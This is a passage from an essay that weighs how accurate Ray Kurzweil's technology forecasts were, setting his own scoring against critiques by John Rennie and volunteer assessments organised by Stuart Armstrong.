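Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy depend greatly on who grades his predictions. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of his predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained 108 predictions for that year. He counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He rated three more as partially correct, two as about ten years early and one, which he called tongue in cheek, as wrong. The first two groups make up 94 percent of the total.

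John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, challenged this score in IEEE Spectrum later that year. He mainly objected that Kurzweil defended his predictions by reinterpreting them. Kurzweil had written that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and he insisted that they were. A 2008 market survey forecast that they would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest by 2015. Kurzweil had also predicted that eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. When Anissimov objected, Kurzweil replied that some such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common.

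Many of the predictions, if read that loosely, were already true when Kurzweil made them. He told the TED conference in February 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010, absorbed into clothing and surroundings. Rennie pointed out that if smartphones count as disappearing computers, members of the audience already had them in their pockets. Even his celebrated 1990 forecast of the internet had precedents. By 1987 the French were using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers.

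Rennie is sometimes too severe. Predicting that a technology will spread is useful even if a few people already own it, and Minitel's success in France didn't show that the rest of the world would follow. Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions were only early. He expected self-driving cars by 2009, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. But Kurzweil began charting technology because inventions fail when their timing is wrong, so he can hardly dismiss timing as a detail. An investor who had prepared for self-driving cars in 2009 would have waited more than a decade for customers. Other predictions were simply wrong, such as uninterrupted economic growth in the United States through 2019, when the economy in fact shrank in 2008 and 2009.

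In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who estimated how far intergalactic probes could travel, asked volunteers to mark the predictions instead. *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) reported that their marks for the 2009 predictions were split roughly evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong considered that good for forecasts made ten years ahead, and it is, since many were quite specific. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019: the results* (2020), 34 volunteers marked 105 of the same book's statements about 2019 and judged more than half clearly false.

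Volunteers can be too strict as well as too lenient, and splitting a paragraph into separate statements can make one mistake count several times. But the volunteers had less reason than Kurzweil to favour either answer, and their method is unlikely to explain the drop between 2009 and 2019 because it was much the same both times. He did worse over twenty years than over ten, although he argues that exponential trends make the long term easier to foresee. The 2029 date comes from the same book as these predictions, but people single it out today because it looks good, so it doesn't show how accurate the rest are.
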